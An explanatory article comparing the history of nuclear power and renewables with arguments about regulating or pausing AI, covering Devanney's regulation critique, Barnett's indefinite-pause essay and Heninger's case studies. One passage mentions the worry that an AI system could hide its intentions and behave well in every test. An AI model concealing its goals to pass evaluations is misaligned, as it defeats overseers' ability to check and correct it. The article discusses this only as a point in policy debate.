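# Nuclear power and renewables as evidence in arguments about AI risk and the pace of technology

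## Two ways of making electricity and three lessons drawn for AI

Nuclear power is electricity made by splitting heavy atoms, usually uranium. It spread quickly through rich countries in the 1960s and 1970s, but construction then more or less stopped in many of them. Solar panels and wind turbines, whose carbon emissions are about as low, supplied almost no electricity in those decades but have grown fast since the 2000s. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this history, especially the nuclear half, because it looks like a case in which rich countries had a powerful technology, had plenty of use for its electricity, and largely stopped building it. Some take it as a warning against regulating AI too heavily, and others as proof that governments can hold AI back. Critics reply that both camps are wrong about what happened to nuclear power.

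Many of these writers are longtermists or are arguing with longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists care a great deal about whether AI might wipe out humanity, and also about whether bad rules might deprive future generations of an enormously useful technology. This is part of why people who mainly write about AI are interested in a 1970s dispute about power stations.

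### How the plants work

In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and more neutrons, and those neutrons split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The heat boils water into steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator, much as in a coal plant, but the fuel is different. One small ceramic pellet of uranium yields about as much energy as 150 gallons of oil, according to *Nuclear explained*, a primer from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics. Fuel is therefore a minor expense, and most of the money goes into building the plant.

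A reactor's chain reaction can stop in seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat long afterwards because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive. If cooling fails, the core can melt. Spent fuel stays dangerous for a very long time, and some of the same technology can help a country make nuclear weapons. Coal plants have none of these problems, but their smoke kills far more people than nuclear power does.

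In a solar panel, light frees electrons in a sheet of semiconductor and a current flows, with no steam or moving parts. In a wind turbine, moving air turns blades that drive a generator. Neither needs fuel or can melt down, but their output rises and falls with the wind and sun, which EIA describes as varying "both daily and seasonally".

The machines also differ greatly in size. A large modern reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt, or a billion watts. According to the Department of Energy's *How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?* (2024), that equals 294 land-based wind turbines of average American size, or 1.887 million solar panels. A developer can put up ten turbines, see how they do, and order ten more, but has to build a large reactor whole before seeing how it does.

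Building time depends at least partly on size. For its forecasts, EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) allows six years to build a nuclear plant, three for a wind farm and two for a solar farm. Six years is optimistic for a reactor. The seven reactors that started up in 2024 took an average of 9.6 years from the start of construction to grid connection, according to WISE International (2025), which campaigns against nuclear power.

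### Terms for cost, output and safety

**Overnight cost** is what a power plant would cost per kilowatt of capacity if it were built instantly, with no interest during construction. It is useful for comparing designs, but it understates the cost of plants that are slow to build, because an owner who borrows billions pays interest for years before selling any electricity.

**Capacity factor** is a plant's actual yearly output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. According to the Department of Energy, American reactors had a capacity factor of more than 92% in 2024, compared with 34.3% for wind and 23.4% for solar. Matching a one-gigawatt reactor's yearly output therefore takes nearly four gigawatts of solar (over seven million panels) or about 2.7 gigawatts of wind (nearly 800 turbines).

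**Levelized cost** is the average cost of a unit of electricity over a plant's lifetime, including construction, fuel and upkeep. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) gives the latest official American estimates, and the table below lists them alongside the other figures.

| | Nuclear | Onshore wind | Solar farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant size assumed (megawatts) | 2,156 | 200 | 150 |
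| Lead time (years) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Overnight cost per kilowatt (2024 dollars) | $7,449 | $1,626 | $1,379 |
| US capacity factor, 2024 | over 92% | 34.3% | 23.4% |
| Levelized cost per megawatt-hour, plants opening in 2031 (2025 dollars, after tax credits) | $87.81 | $56.75 | $58.33 |

Any single row of this table can mislead. A reactor's overnight cost is more than five times that of a solar farm. But dividing each overnight cost by the capacity factor gives the price of a kilowatt that runs all year, and by that measure a reactor costs only about 1.4 times as much as solar and 1.7 times as much as wind. Levelized cost is a fairer measure, but it ignores what a plant's electricity is worth at the hour it arrives. EIA itself calls direct comparisons of levelized cost across technologies misleading, and gives the example of 2031, when it expects developers to add a good deal of wind but almost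 no solar, although the two cost about the same on average.

The levelized figure's main omission is **firm power**, electricity that is available when wanted, whatever the weather. Reactors, gas plants and coal plants supply it, but solar and wind do not unless someone pays for storage or backup. In the same EIA estimates, electricity from a solar farm with four-hour batteries costs $94.20 per megawatt-hour, more than the nuclear figure, and four hours of storage would not supply a city through a week of little sun. Some reactors can also turn their output down to follow demand, as French ones do, but they then generate less of the electricity they could. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power that Jeffrey Heninger wrote for a research group on the future of AI, puts French capacity factors at about 70%, against about 90% for American plants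 that run at full power.

The dispute over reactor costs involves three more terms, all from radiation regulation. The **linear no-threshold model** assumes that harm from radiation is proportional to dose and that no dose is too small to cause harm. It therefore predicts deaths even from very small exposures if enough people receive them. For example, if some dose causes ten cancers in a thousand people, the model implies that a thousandth of that dose, given to each of a million people, also causes ten.

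**ALARA** is the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. It follows fairly naturally from the linear model, because if every dose does some harm, meeting the limit is no reason to stop reducing doses. How far they must be reduced then depends on how "reasonably" is interpreted and who decides what a further reduction is worth.

A **regulatory ratchet** is the tendency of regulators to tighten safety rules after each problem and seldom loosen them. In the United States, the tightening would come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors. People disagree about how much of the cost of reactors comes from such rules and how much comes from bad management, rising wages or the difficulty of the work.

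### From the ordering boom to Vogtle

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that fission would make electricity too cheap to meter. Time's *Atomic Power's Future* called this "naive optimism" a generation later, but for a while the industry seemed to be heading that way. The first fully commercial American plants started up in 1960 with about 250 megawatts each, and by the end of the decade utilities were ordering units of more than 1,000 megawatts, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*.

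U.S. utilities ordered 7 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 29 in 1967, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Orders then dipped before rising to a peak of 42 in 1973. Official forecasts rose as well. The magazine *Resources* reported that the Atomic Energy Commission thought in 1967 that the country would most likely have around 150 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, but it had only about 52 gigawatts that year.

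AI writers quote a 1973 forecast by the Atomic Energy Commission that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. Heninger (2023), in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, points out that earlier projections were even higher. The actual share in 2000 was 19.8%, and it has stayed near 20% since about 1990. The capacity forecasts were even further off. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the low case in the Commission's last forecasts was 850 gigawatts by 2000, which its successor agency cut to 625 in 1975. Actual capacity in 2000 was 98 gigawatts.

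American orders for nuclear reactors collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. Orders fell from 42 in 1973 to 28 in 1974 and 4 in 1975. From 1975 through 1978, American utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. The accident did not cause the collapse, but it may well have prevented a recovery, since EIA's table shows no further orders through 2003. By then, buyers had cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors that Americans had ever ordered.

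Plants already under construction kept opening for years, so the number of working reactors did not peak until 1990, at 112. The fleet then shrank slightly but produced more electricity, because operators learned to keep their plants running more of the time, even though the building of new reactors had stalled. The average capacity factor rose from 66% in 1990 to 88% in 2000.

France, by contrast, chose nuclear power. It had little oil, and after the 1973 oil crisis its government adopted the Messmer Plan to switch the country's electricity generation to nuclear reactors. It did so without a public or parliamentary debate. There were large protests, but they mostly failed. In 2021 reactors made about 68% of French electricity, the highest share in the world.

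Two later accidents turned other countries against nuclear power. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and by 1990 Italy had closed all four of its plants. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima in Japan, and several cores melted. Japan's government has attributed one death to the radiation. Germany had only recently dropped a plan to phase out its reactors, but after the accident led to large protests, Angela Merkel's government restored it. The last German reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the war in Ukraine.

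That same year the United States opened Vogtle 3, in Georgia, a reactor it had started building in the twenty-first century. It began commercial operation in July 2023, and its twin, Vogtle 4, followed in April 2024. According to EIA's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024), the two reactors were expected to cost $14 billion and open in 2016 and 2017, but they cost more than $30 billion and each opened about seven years late. When Vogtle 4 opened, nobody was building another reactor in the country.

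The world's reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 9% of all electricity, and Asia led the growth, according to World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). But solar and wind have grown much faster. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, had a working silicon solar cell in 1954, the year of Strauss's prediction, but almost nobody used solar cells to power a grid for the next half century. In 2005 wind and large solar plants together made less than 1% of American electricity. By 2025 they made 17%, according to the EIA data in OK Energy Today's *Wind/solar generated 17% of US electricity in 2025* (2026). That is close to the share supplied by the country's reactors.

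### The three lessons

The AI proposal that nuclear power most often comes up against is an **AI pause**, a legally enforced halt to the development of more capable AI systems, brief or indefinite. A related idea is the **warning shot**: a visible accident, short of catastrophe, that might move the public or governments to act. AI Impacts describes Fukushima as "vaguely like a warning shot" for Germany, in that the consequences were not so terrible and the political response was decisive all the same. (It adds that such responses are not always well considered.)

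Out of this history, people draw three different lessons for AI:

- Do not over-regulate AI, because safety rules made reactors too expensive to build, the public lost a clean and safe source of power, and heavy rules for AI would waste its benefits in the same way.
- AI can be restrained, because if ordinary agencies, courts and protesters could stop something as valuable as nuclear power, then governments can slow or stop AI without extraordinary powers.
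- Cost structure and design, more than rules, decide how fast a technology spreads, so the fate of a huge, slow, site-built machine says little about what regulation would do to AI.

People who warn against over-regulation and people who want a pause are usually on opposite sides of the AI debate, but both think regulation was mainly what stopped nuclear power. They disagree about whether to do the same again. Heninger draws on both views. In his case study for AI Impacts, he counts the American rules as a serious loss of money and lives, and in his essay he cites the same episode as evidence that a society can stop a frightening technology and carry on more or less as before. These positions are compatible, because a policy can be a mistake for reactors and still show what is possible for AI, if AI is the more dangerous of the two. The argument from cost structure challenges both sides,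 because if it is right, regulation never had the power they credit it with.

Renewables rarely appear in these arguments. Writers on AI safety mostly cite nuclear power by itself, or in a list with other technologies that governments or public opinion held back, such as geoengineering and human cloning. Heninger's essay mentions solar panels once, alongside ballpoint pens, as examples of technologies too harmless to threaten humanity. The case study includes wind and solar in its cost tables but draws no lesson from them.

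One stalled technology cannot show by itself what stalled it. American reactors faced tightening regulation, frightened neighbours, high interest rates, and projects so large that one failure could ruin a utility, all at roughly the same time. Solar and wind are low-carbon sources that sold power to the same grids in the same decades, but they faced different barriers. For most of that period they were too expensive, and the weather still limits them. Comparing them with reactors helps show which obstacles mattered, but it is not a clean experiment, because a solar panel differs from a reactor in size, price, danger and political support all at once. Readers can still cite the difference in danger to blame regulation, or the difference in size to blame economics.

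## The view that reactors show the danger of regulating AI too heavily

This view's account of nuclear power comes mainly from one book, Jack Devanney's *Why Nuclear Power has been a Flop* (2020). Devanney is a naval architect who worked for American navy yards, later managed the building of supertankers in South Korea, and turned to nuclear power late in life. He argues that reactors are naturally cheap, and that early ones could compete with coal and oil even when those fuels were as cheap as they have ever been. He blames the later rise in cost on a system of regulation that gave nobody a reason to stop adding requirements. Jason Crawford (2021), who writes about the history of technological progress, summarised the book at length and found its arguments compelling, but said he didn't yet know enough to evaluate them fully.

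### A regulator with nothing to gain

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to approve a reactor. If she approves it and it runs well, its customers get cheap electricity and its investors make money, but she gets no credit. If it has a serious accident, she may lose her job. Crawford describes this as "no upside, only downside" for the regulator. Devanney concludes that her safest course would be to approve nothing, except that an agency without applicants has no work, so she approves just enough to keep some of them applying. He doesn't think such people are hostile to nuclear power, and says most of them joined the NRC because they believed in it.

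Devanney also suspects a financial motive. The NRC charges applicants nearly $300 for each hour it spends on a review, which can total hundreds of millions of dollars, and the payments stop once it approves the application. This part of the theory is weaker because operating reactors also pay the NRC, about $4.6 million a year each. Devanney concedes this in a footnote after a reader pointed it out, but replies that the sum is far smaller and goes to a different part of the agency.

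Incentives like these might explain why a regulator keeps wanting more safety, but a firm legal limit would still stop her somewhere. ALARA removes that stopping point. *ALARA*, a short essay by Devanney, recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission proposed the rule in 1971 and the government formally adopted it in 1975. In practice, he says, regulators treat a reduction in radiation as "reasonable" if the plant can afford it and still compete with other power stations. Suppose an engineer finds a way to cut a reactor's cost by a fifth. The plant can now afford more shielding, so the regulator asks for it, and the saving is gone. An investor who expects this won't pay for the engineer's work.

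Taken literally, this rule should stop pushing up costs once a reactor costs as much as a coal plant. Devanney uses the history of fuel prices to explain why reactors ended up costing more. Fossil fuels became much more expensive in the 1970s, so reactors could meet a lot of new rules and still compete, and companies in a hurry to open plants stopped arguing with the regulators. Coal got cheaper again from about 1980. Coal companies could cut their costs as prices fell, but the nuclear industry could not get rid of rules that had been affordable only when coal was expensive.

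Under its written definition of ALARA, the NRC is supposed to weigh the economics of an improvement against the benefit to public health, so Devanney's complaint must be about how regulators apply the rule. He points out that one plant needed 670,000 yards of cable in 1973, and by 1978 the same kind of plant needed 1,267,000. Digital electronics should have reduced the amount, but regulators forbade engineers to send several signals down one wire. He also cites the Sequoyah plant, where government auditors counted 23 cases in which builders had to add something, or tear it out and rebuild it, because the requirements had changed. Its owner had planned to open it in 1973 for $300 million, but it opened in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. High inflation accounts for some of that increase, and economists dispute how much of such increases came from rules.

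His most memorable example comes from a laboratory in Idaho, where a forklift dripped some water from a spent-fuel pool onto a road. The laboratory dug up the forklift's whole half-mile path and hired a company to repave the road. The new surface contained slag that was naturally more radioactive than the material it replaced. But this was a federal research site, not a commercial power plant, so the story illustrates an attitude to radiation better than it illustrates regulation by the NRC.

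Devanney has an interest in the outcome, since his company, ThorCon, has been trying to build a new kind of reactor in Indonesia. Crawford also noticed that the book doesn't make its economic model explicit, doesn't discuss weapons proliferation, and says little about utilities, some of which he believes have profits guaranteed by law and so have less reason to keep costs down.

Both the book and the review would keep reactors regulated. Devanney would set a fixed radiation limit and enforce nothing stricter. He would let companies build and test prototypes under supervision, and let independent arbitrators overrule the regulator. Crawford also lists a tax on each unit of nuclear electricity to fund the NRC, so the agency would benefit when reactors ran. Applied to AI, these proposals are advice about how to write rules, and someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could still follow them.

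### Barnett's three routes to a lasting ban

Matthew Barnett, who writes about forecasting AI, made the comparison in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He put the chance that society will impose such a pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined the pause as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world of no restrictions. Advanced AI, in his definition, is a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thinking.

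Barnett's range is for the chance of ending up with a long ban by any route, not the chance that a temporary pause, once adopted, would become permanent. A ban that governments lifted after eleven years would count if nobody had known in advance when it would end, but a six-month pause would not. Barnett gives no calculation behind the range, which is so wide that it is best read as a claim that the possibility deserves attention.

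He describes roughly three ways it could happen:

- Governments could write an indefinite ban into law because they feared AI in general, much as people now fear human cloning.
- Governments could impose a temporary pause and then extend it. Barnett's example is Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, which was meant to last three months and became part of a plan to close every reactor.
- Governments could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that the effect was the same as a ban. This is where American reactors come in. Building one is legal, but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, which he puts down partly to regulators' ability to "ratchet up restrictions without an obvious limit".

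Barnett expects that a temporary AI pause would be extended by default, because of what people would demand before ending it. Many people who worry about AI think a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. Good behavior in every test would not rule this out, since a model hiding its intentions would also behave well. If the law required companies to "prove" that a system was safe, they would need a way to read its intentions directly, which would take a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Without one, Barnett doubts that companies could meet the standard in decades, let alone six months.

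Nuclear regulation has a similar problem. Crawford gives the example of NuScale, which designed a small reactor that uses boron to control the chain reaction. Official advisers worried that the boron might not circulate properly during emergency cooling, which could let the core start up again, and the company could not persuade them otherwise with computer models. Devanney proposes building a reactor and testing it, but the NRC requires a licence even for a test reactor, and NuScale could not get one until it had settled such questions. An AI pause that banned training more capable models would create the same problem, because nobody could build those models to test them. A law that only controlled the release of models would avoid this.

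The NRC did certify NuScale's design in 2023, so it was possible to escape the trap. Reactor regulators accept estimates of the probability of an accident and don't require proof that one is impossible. Barnett's argument is strong against a law that requires strict proof, but much weaker against one that requires companies to show that a risk is below a stated level, provided that someone can measure the risk. Measuring the risk that an AI has hidden intentions may be nearly as hard as proving that it has none.

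Another reason Barnett expects extensions is the "compute overhang". Computing power would keep getting cheaper during a pause, so ending it could let developers train far more capable systems almost overnight. A longer pause would lead to a bigger jump, which governments would be more nervous about allowing. People who feared for their jobs or liked things as they were would also have reasons to keep the ban, even if they had never cared about its original purpose.

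Most of the rest of the essay is about the drawbacks of a long ban. Barnett points out that governments can't get rid of tax havens, and that a country that built advanced AI while others abstained would gain far more than a tax haven does. He argues that the ban would also get harder to enforce. He suggests that training a human-level system might eventually take about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which cost around $1 million when he wrote. Even if an international ban raised the price of hardware by 1,000%, about a decade of ordinary progress could reverse the increase. He concludes that keeping AI banned for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

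American reactors are an awkward example for that last argument because they went unbuilt without a police state, a point Jeffrey Heninger has made against Barnett. One commenter on the essay objected that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely, because governments would give up the pause rather than accept it. Another said that supporters of a moratorium mostly wanted to hold back dangerous systems while safety research continued and experts approved particular uses. Barnett replied that many people really were asking for an indefinite pause, and that he took them at their word.

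Although he cites American reactors as a warning, he ends by saying that he is sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for deploying powerful systems.

### The example in 2025 and 2026

More recent writers have used reactors to argue about who should regulate AI. In The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025), the writer compares nuclear power with electricity. Governments never created a Department of Electricity to write one code for houses, toys and toasters. They regulated each use separately, and this worked reasonably well. In 1946, by contrast, the United States gave a single body, the Atomic Energy Commission, control over everything atomic. The writer reports that many energy analysts blame this centralisation, and the bureaucracy and lawsuits that came with it, for the slowdown in new reactors. The moral is that no single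 agency or treaty should govern AI in all its uses. (The same writer thinks that American politicians made the opposite mistake with the internet, by giving online businesses special treatment.)

The dates don't fit this lesson very well. Utilities ordered reactors in record numbers under the Atomic Energy Commission, whose duties included promoting nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the NRC, which had no such duty. That looks like better evidence for Devanney's theory that the trouble comes from a regulator getting no credit for electricity. But that evidence isn't very clean either, because the Commission itself proposed ALARA, and orders were already falling in 1974.

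Many people in the industry that AI rules would affect dislike the NRC. ProPublica reports that the commission has critics "especially in Silicon Valley", who see it as an obstacle to innovation. But in October 2026 a former safety lead at OpenAI asked for AI to be regulated like nuclear plants (Chen 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

### Three claims that need different evidence

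People who use the reactor example as a warning tend to treat three independent claims as one: rules grow by themselves, temporary halts become permanent, and people don't see the harm that delay causes.

Devanney has a good example of rules being tightened without an accident or a scientific discovery to justify it, which is the kind of evidence one would want for the claim that rules grow by themselves. In 1957 an American advisory council on radiation set a yearly limit for the public that was about a thirtieth of the international limit from 1951. The council admitted that its changes were "not the result of positive evidence of damage". However, the council only gave advice. It licensed no reactors and charged no fees for reviewing them, so Devanney's theory of the regulator's incentives doesn't explain what it did. He blames a mistaken scientific theory about genetic damage.

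If regulators' incentives are the cause, the same thing should happen wherever regulators have the same incentives. Aviation regulators get blamed for crashes and get no credit for safe flights, yet air travel became cheap and ordinary. Crawford repeats Devanney's praise for the airline industry, which investigates its crashes openly and doesn't promise that there will never be another. Perhaps the difference is that aviation has no equivalent of ALARA. If so, the open-ended standard did more damage than the incentives, which would be encouraging for AI, because lawmakers can choose the standard.

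The NRC's recent record is also a problem for the claim. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong by transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), notes that after interest in reactors revived in the 2000s, the agency licensed fourteen new ones, but companies built only two. A regulator trying to approve as little as possible is unlikely to have licensed fourteen. The post does call ALARA bad, but it also lists competition from natural gas and stagnant demand for electricity as major obstacles, and its author finds it hard to rank the three. Devanney's supporters could reply that a licence does not show what the licensed design costs, and that decades of rules had shaped those designs.

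Strict regulation can also be loosened. In 2025 the White House ordered the NRC to shorten its licensing timelines and to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation limits, according to AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*, which opposes the changes. President Trump also fired one of the commissioners, which ProPublica says had never happened before. The radiation rules may take longer to change. In *Humanity has been Twice Blest*, Devanney wrote that the date on which he had expected the NRC to propose new rules on the linear no-threshold model had passed. Still, it took about fifty years from the adoption of ALARA for a president to push this hard in the other direction, which is a long time to keep the rules if they were a mistake.

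Supporting the claim that temporary halts become permanent requires a list of moratoriums compiled without regard to how they ended. Barnett doesn't have such a list, but he acknowledges counterexamples and begins with three moratoriums that ended quickly. The table lists these three alongside his examples of halts that lasted.

| Halt | Began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from different organisms) | 1974 | Scientists agreed safety guidelines in 1975 and resumed |
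| Some genetic screening, by order of the US drug regulator | 2013 | The regulator began allowing tests again in 2015 |
| US funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous | 2014 | The government lifted it in 2017 |
| Nuclear tests above ground | 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a treaty banned such tests in 1963 |
| Human cloning and inheritable gene editing | Various | Bans remain in many countries |
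| German nuclear power | 2011 | Parliament voted the same year to close all reactors |

Barnett counts the nuclear test moratorium as one that lasted, but it broke down before governments agreed to the test ban treaty. After the breakdown, the nuclear powers tested heavily, and fallout over Britain peaked in 1963, according to Devanney. The treaty was a new decision that governments made after seeing what happened without a ban.

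Germany is a better example for Barnett. Days after the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government took the country's oldest reactors offline for three months while it reviewed the safety of all of them. Those reactors never went back into regular service. But a large movement already wanted to restore the country's old phase-out plan, and the moratorium gave it an opportunity. This supports Barnett's warning that people with other motives can take over a pause, but it is weaker evidence that pauses last through inertia alone.

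The DNA moratorium ended because scientists wrote down precautions that laboratories could take. This fits Barnett's worry about proof fairly well, because a pause is easier to end if someone has set an achievable condition for ending it. We can't learn how often this happens from half a dozen cases that he picked for his argument.

Showing that the harm of delay goes unseen requires an estimate of that harm and some sign that the people in charge ignored it. Nuclear power is a good case to examine. A reactor accident has identifiable victims, but nobody can trace a particular death from coal smoke to a particular reactor that a utility cancelled. Researchers can still estimate the total, because they know roughly what coal smoke does to people. Nobody has comparable data on the benefits of advanced AI. Barnett expects enormous wealth and faster cures for disease and ageing, but these are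 forecasts, as are the catastrophes that the other side predicts. A reactor that was never built also has no customers to complain about the delay, while a paused AI industry would have existing users, companies and investors to do so.

Even people who agreed on an estimate of the harm could disagree about whether a pause was worth it. Barnett disagrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a delay of more than ten million years could be justified if it cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Bostrom's conclusion follows if future people count as much as present ones and people now alive are replaceable, but Barnett doubts both assumptions. If the people alive today have a special claim, a delay of a few decades is a serious loss, because many of them would die before AI could help them.

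## The view that reactors show AI can be halted or licensed

People who want to restrain AI cite nuclear power in two ways. Some cite the reactors that Americans never built as evidence that a country can stop a valuable technology. Others want AI developers to meet the same requirements for licences, inspections and backup systems as operating reactors. The two arguments conflict slightly, because the second group admires the licensing system that the first group credits with stopping construction.

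### Four countries and one temptation

Jeffrey Heninger's case study is part of an AI Impacts project on **resisted technological temptations**. AI Impacts uses this term for technologies that some actors had strong incentives to pursue but held back from because of harms that wouldn't fall directly on them. A product that a company drops because nobody will buy it doesn't count. If there are real cases, they contradict the claim, often made about AI, that somebody always builds whatever is valuable enough.

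Heninger sorts countries into four types, each with a leading example.

| Example | Position on reactors (2023) | How the country got there | Other countries like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Embraces them | Government plan after the 1973 oil crisis | Sweden, Ukraine and Finland also rely on them heavily |
| United States | Keeps them but builds almost none | Increasingly strict safety rules | None named |
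| Germany | Is closing the last of them | Decision by the national government after Fukushima | Spain, Belgium, Switzerland, Taiwan |
| Italy | Has had none since 1990 | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 | Austria, Denmark and Ireland outlaw them |

Italy is the clearest case of a nuclear ban that lasted. In a 1987 referendum, the anti-nuclear side won 70% to 80% of the vote on each of three technical questions. A government elected in 2008 called the result a terrible mistake, put its cost at more than €50 billion, and started planning new reactors. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

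In the United States, by contrast, nobody decided to stop building reactors. Local protesters defeated a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and similar groups later blocked others, but they never defeated nuclear power in national politics. Heninger thinks the NRC's rules were what held it back nationally. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, and he calls the result almost a de facto moratorium.

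Heninger is uncertain why the rules tightened so much. One possibility is Devanney's explanation, that the NRC had no reason to care whether plants opened. Another is that activists deliberately used safety rules to slow nuclear power. Telling the two apart would take research into what individual people at the agency wanted, which Heninger didn't attempt. If activists did it on purpose, people who want to stop AI have a method to copy. If it was an unintended result of the NRC's incentives, the American case shows that rules can stop a technology, but not how to bring that about or how to stop at the right point.

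The American case also fits the definition badly. A utility wasn't resisting a temptation if it built a coal plant because it expected to lose money on a reactor. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no utility can sell. Germany fits better because its government knowingly closed working plants.

Heninger concludes that political decisions can settle whether a technology gets used, that politicians and the public can react decisively to a warning shot, that small groups can block single projects and grow into national movements, and that clumsy regulation can slow a technology dramatically or even stop it. The first conclusion seems right, at least for individual countries. France and Italy are neighbours and could buy the same reactors, yet France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them and Italy has none, though importing French electricity makes Italy's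 ban easier to maintain. The last conclusion depends on how much of the rise in reactor costs came from regulation, which economists dispute. Political decisions can also be reversed, as when Belgium, which Heninger listed among the countries closing their reactors, repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

### What nuclear power has in common with two other cases

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares nuclear power with geoengineering (here, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The value at stake was enormous in each case. For nuclear power in America, Heninger estimates it at tens of billions of dollars a year, along with thousands or tens of thousands of lives.

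The general finding is that social norms can hold back even technologies this valuable, especially when enforceable rules back the norms up. An executive would damage his reputation just by suggesting that a reactor be built without following the safety rules. Scientists can strongly influence such norms early in a technology's life, but they can also undo them. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

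AI Impacts also found that restricting the use of a technology tends to slow its improvement. Companies that build few reactors get little practice at building them cheaply, so reactors stay expensive and companies keep building few. It is unclear whether restricting use would slow AI in the same way, since a developer might make a dangerous system more capable without releasing it.

Other differences also cast doubt on whether the lessons carry over to AI. Geoengineering was a small field when researchers made it taboo, while AI already has many people whose careers depend on it. A data centre training a new AI model may look just like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is easy to recognise. AI Impacts also expects companies to keep more of the value they create with AI than utilities could with reactors, so they would be more tempted to build it.

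The difference that worries me least about reactors and most about AI, a reader might say, is how much failure each allows.

If two reactors are about twice as dangerous as one, halving the number of reactors halves the danger. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, restraint on AI has to be nearly complete. Restraint on nuclear power never came close to that, and hundreds of reactors are running today. AI Impacts accepts that rules on AI might not be enough even if they worked as well as those on nuclear power have.

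### A forecast from 1978

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that Americans would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. Nuclear power was supposed to be the future, so the listener would probably expect the cause to be a disaster, such as a nuclear war, an economic collapse, or a police state. Instead, safety rules made reactors uneconomical, and the rest of the economy kept growing, though probably a little more slowly than it otherwise would have.

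Heninger admits the dates aren't quite fair, since they run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another, and many reactors opened in between. A more careful version is that Americans never finished a reactor they began building between 1978 and 2013. That would still have surprised most people in 1978.

Heninger is arguing against people who think a future without advanced AI would be terrible. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once wrote that the alternative to making such AI go well was to wait for the asteroid. The blogger Scott Alexander saw a more than 50% chance that, without AI, people would "end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. Matthew Barnett and the writer Nora Belrose feared the kind of government that a lasting ban would need. Heninger thinks they all make the same mistake as the 1978 listener, who assumed that only something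 dramatic could stop an important technology.

They expect a police state because they think researchers would move to countries without a ban, and that better algorithms would eventually let someone build a dangerous system on a home computer.

Heninger disputes both steps. Innovation needs educated people, capital, reliable laws and a good deal of luck, so it happens in a few places, and when regulation stops it in one of them, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. Other countries mostly copy what already exists. After Americans stopped building reactors, for example, other countries kept building types that date from before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor is based on one that ran at Oak Ridge from 1965 to 1969. The distinction between innovating and copying matters for AI because people who want a pause mainly fear systems that nobody has built yet.

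As for the home computer, Heninger expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talented people would go elsewhere. He adds that only a few companies can make the most advanced AI hardware, and that the United States often prosecutes people who have moved abroad. These points answer only part of Barnett's case, which also relied on hardware getting cheaper. People would keep improving chips for other purposes during an AI pause.

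A bigger gap in the argument is that Barnett's claim is about a worldwide ban, while the American reactor story is about one country. China and India were each building at least ten reactors when Heninger wrote his case study. Those reactors did Americans no harm, so the American government never needed to stop them. If advanced AI is as dangerous as supporters of a pause believe, a system built in another country could harm everyone. Heninger does give more international examples, including biological weapons, but he points out that the Soviet Union kept developing them after signing a treaty that banned doing so.

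Software is also easier to copy than a power station. One commenter objected that Heninger had left out the bans that failed, such as those on alcohol, illegal drugs and pirated music, and suggested that they failed because people could break them cheaply and without being noticed. Training a leading AI model is a little like building a reactor because it takes a huge amount of hardware, but copying the finished model is more like copying a song.

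Another commenter argued that reactors were politically easy to restrict because they take six to eight years to build and longer to pay for themselves, whereas a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Someone replied that governments didn't yet see AI as much more valuable than other technologies. Britain's strategy document mentioned AI 15 times and nuclear matters 43 times. This was reasonable in 2023, but it is a much weaker point now that the White House has issued an accord on "super intelligence".

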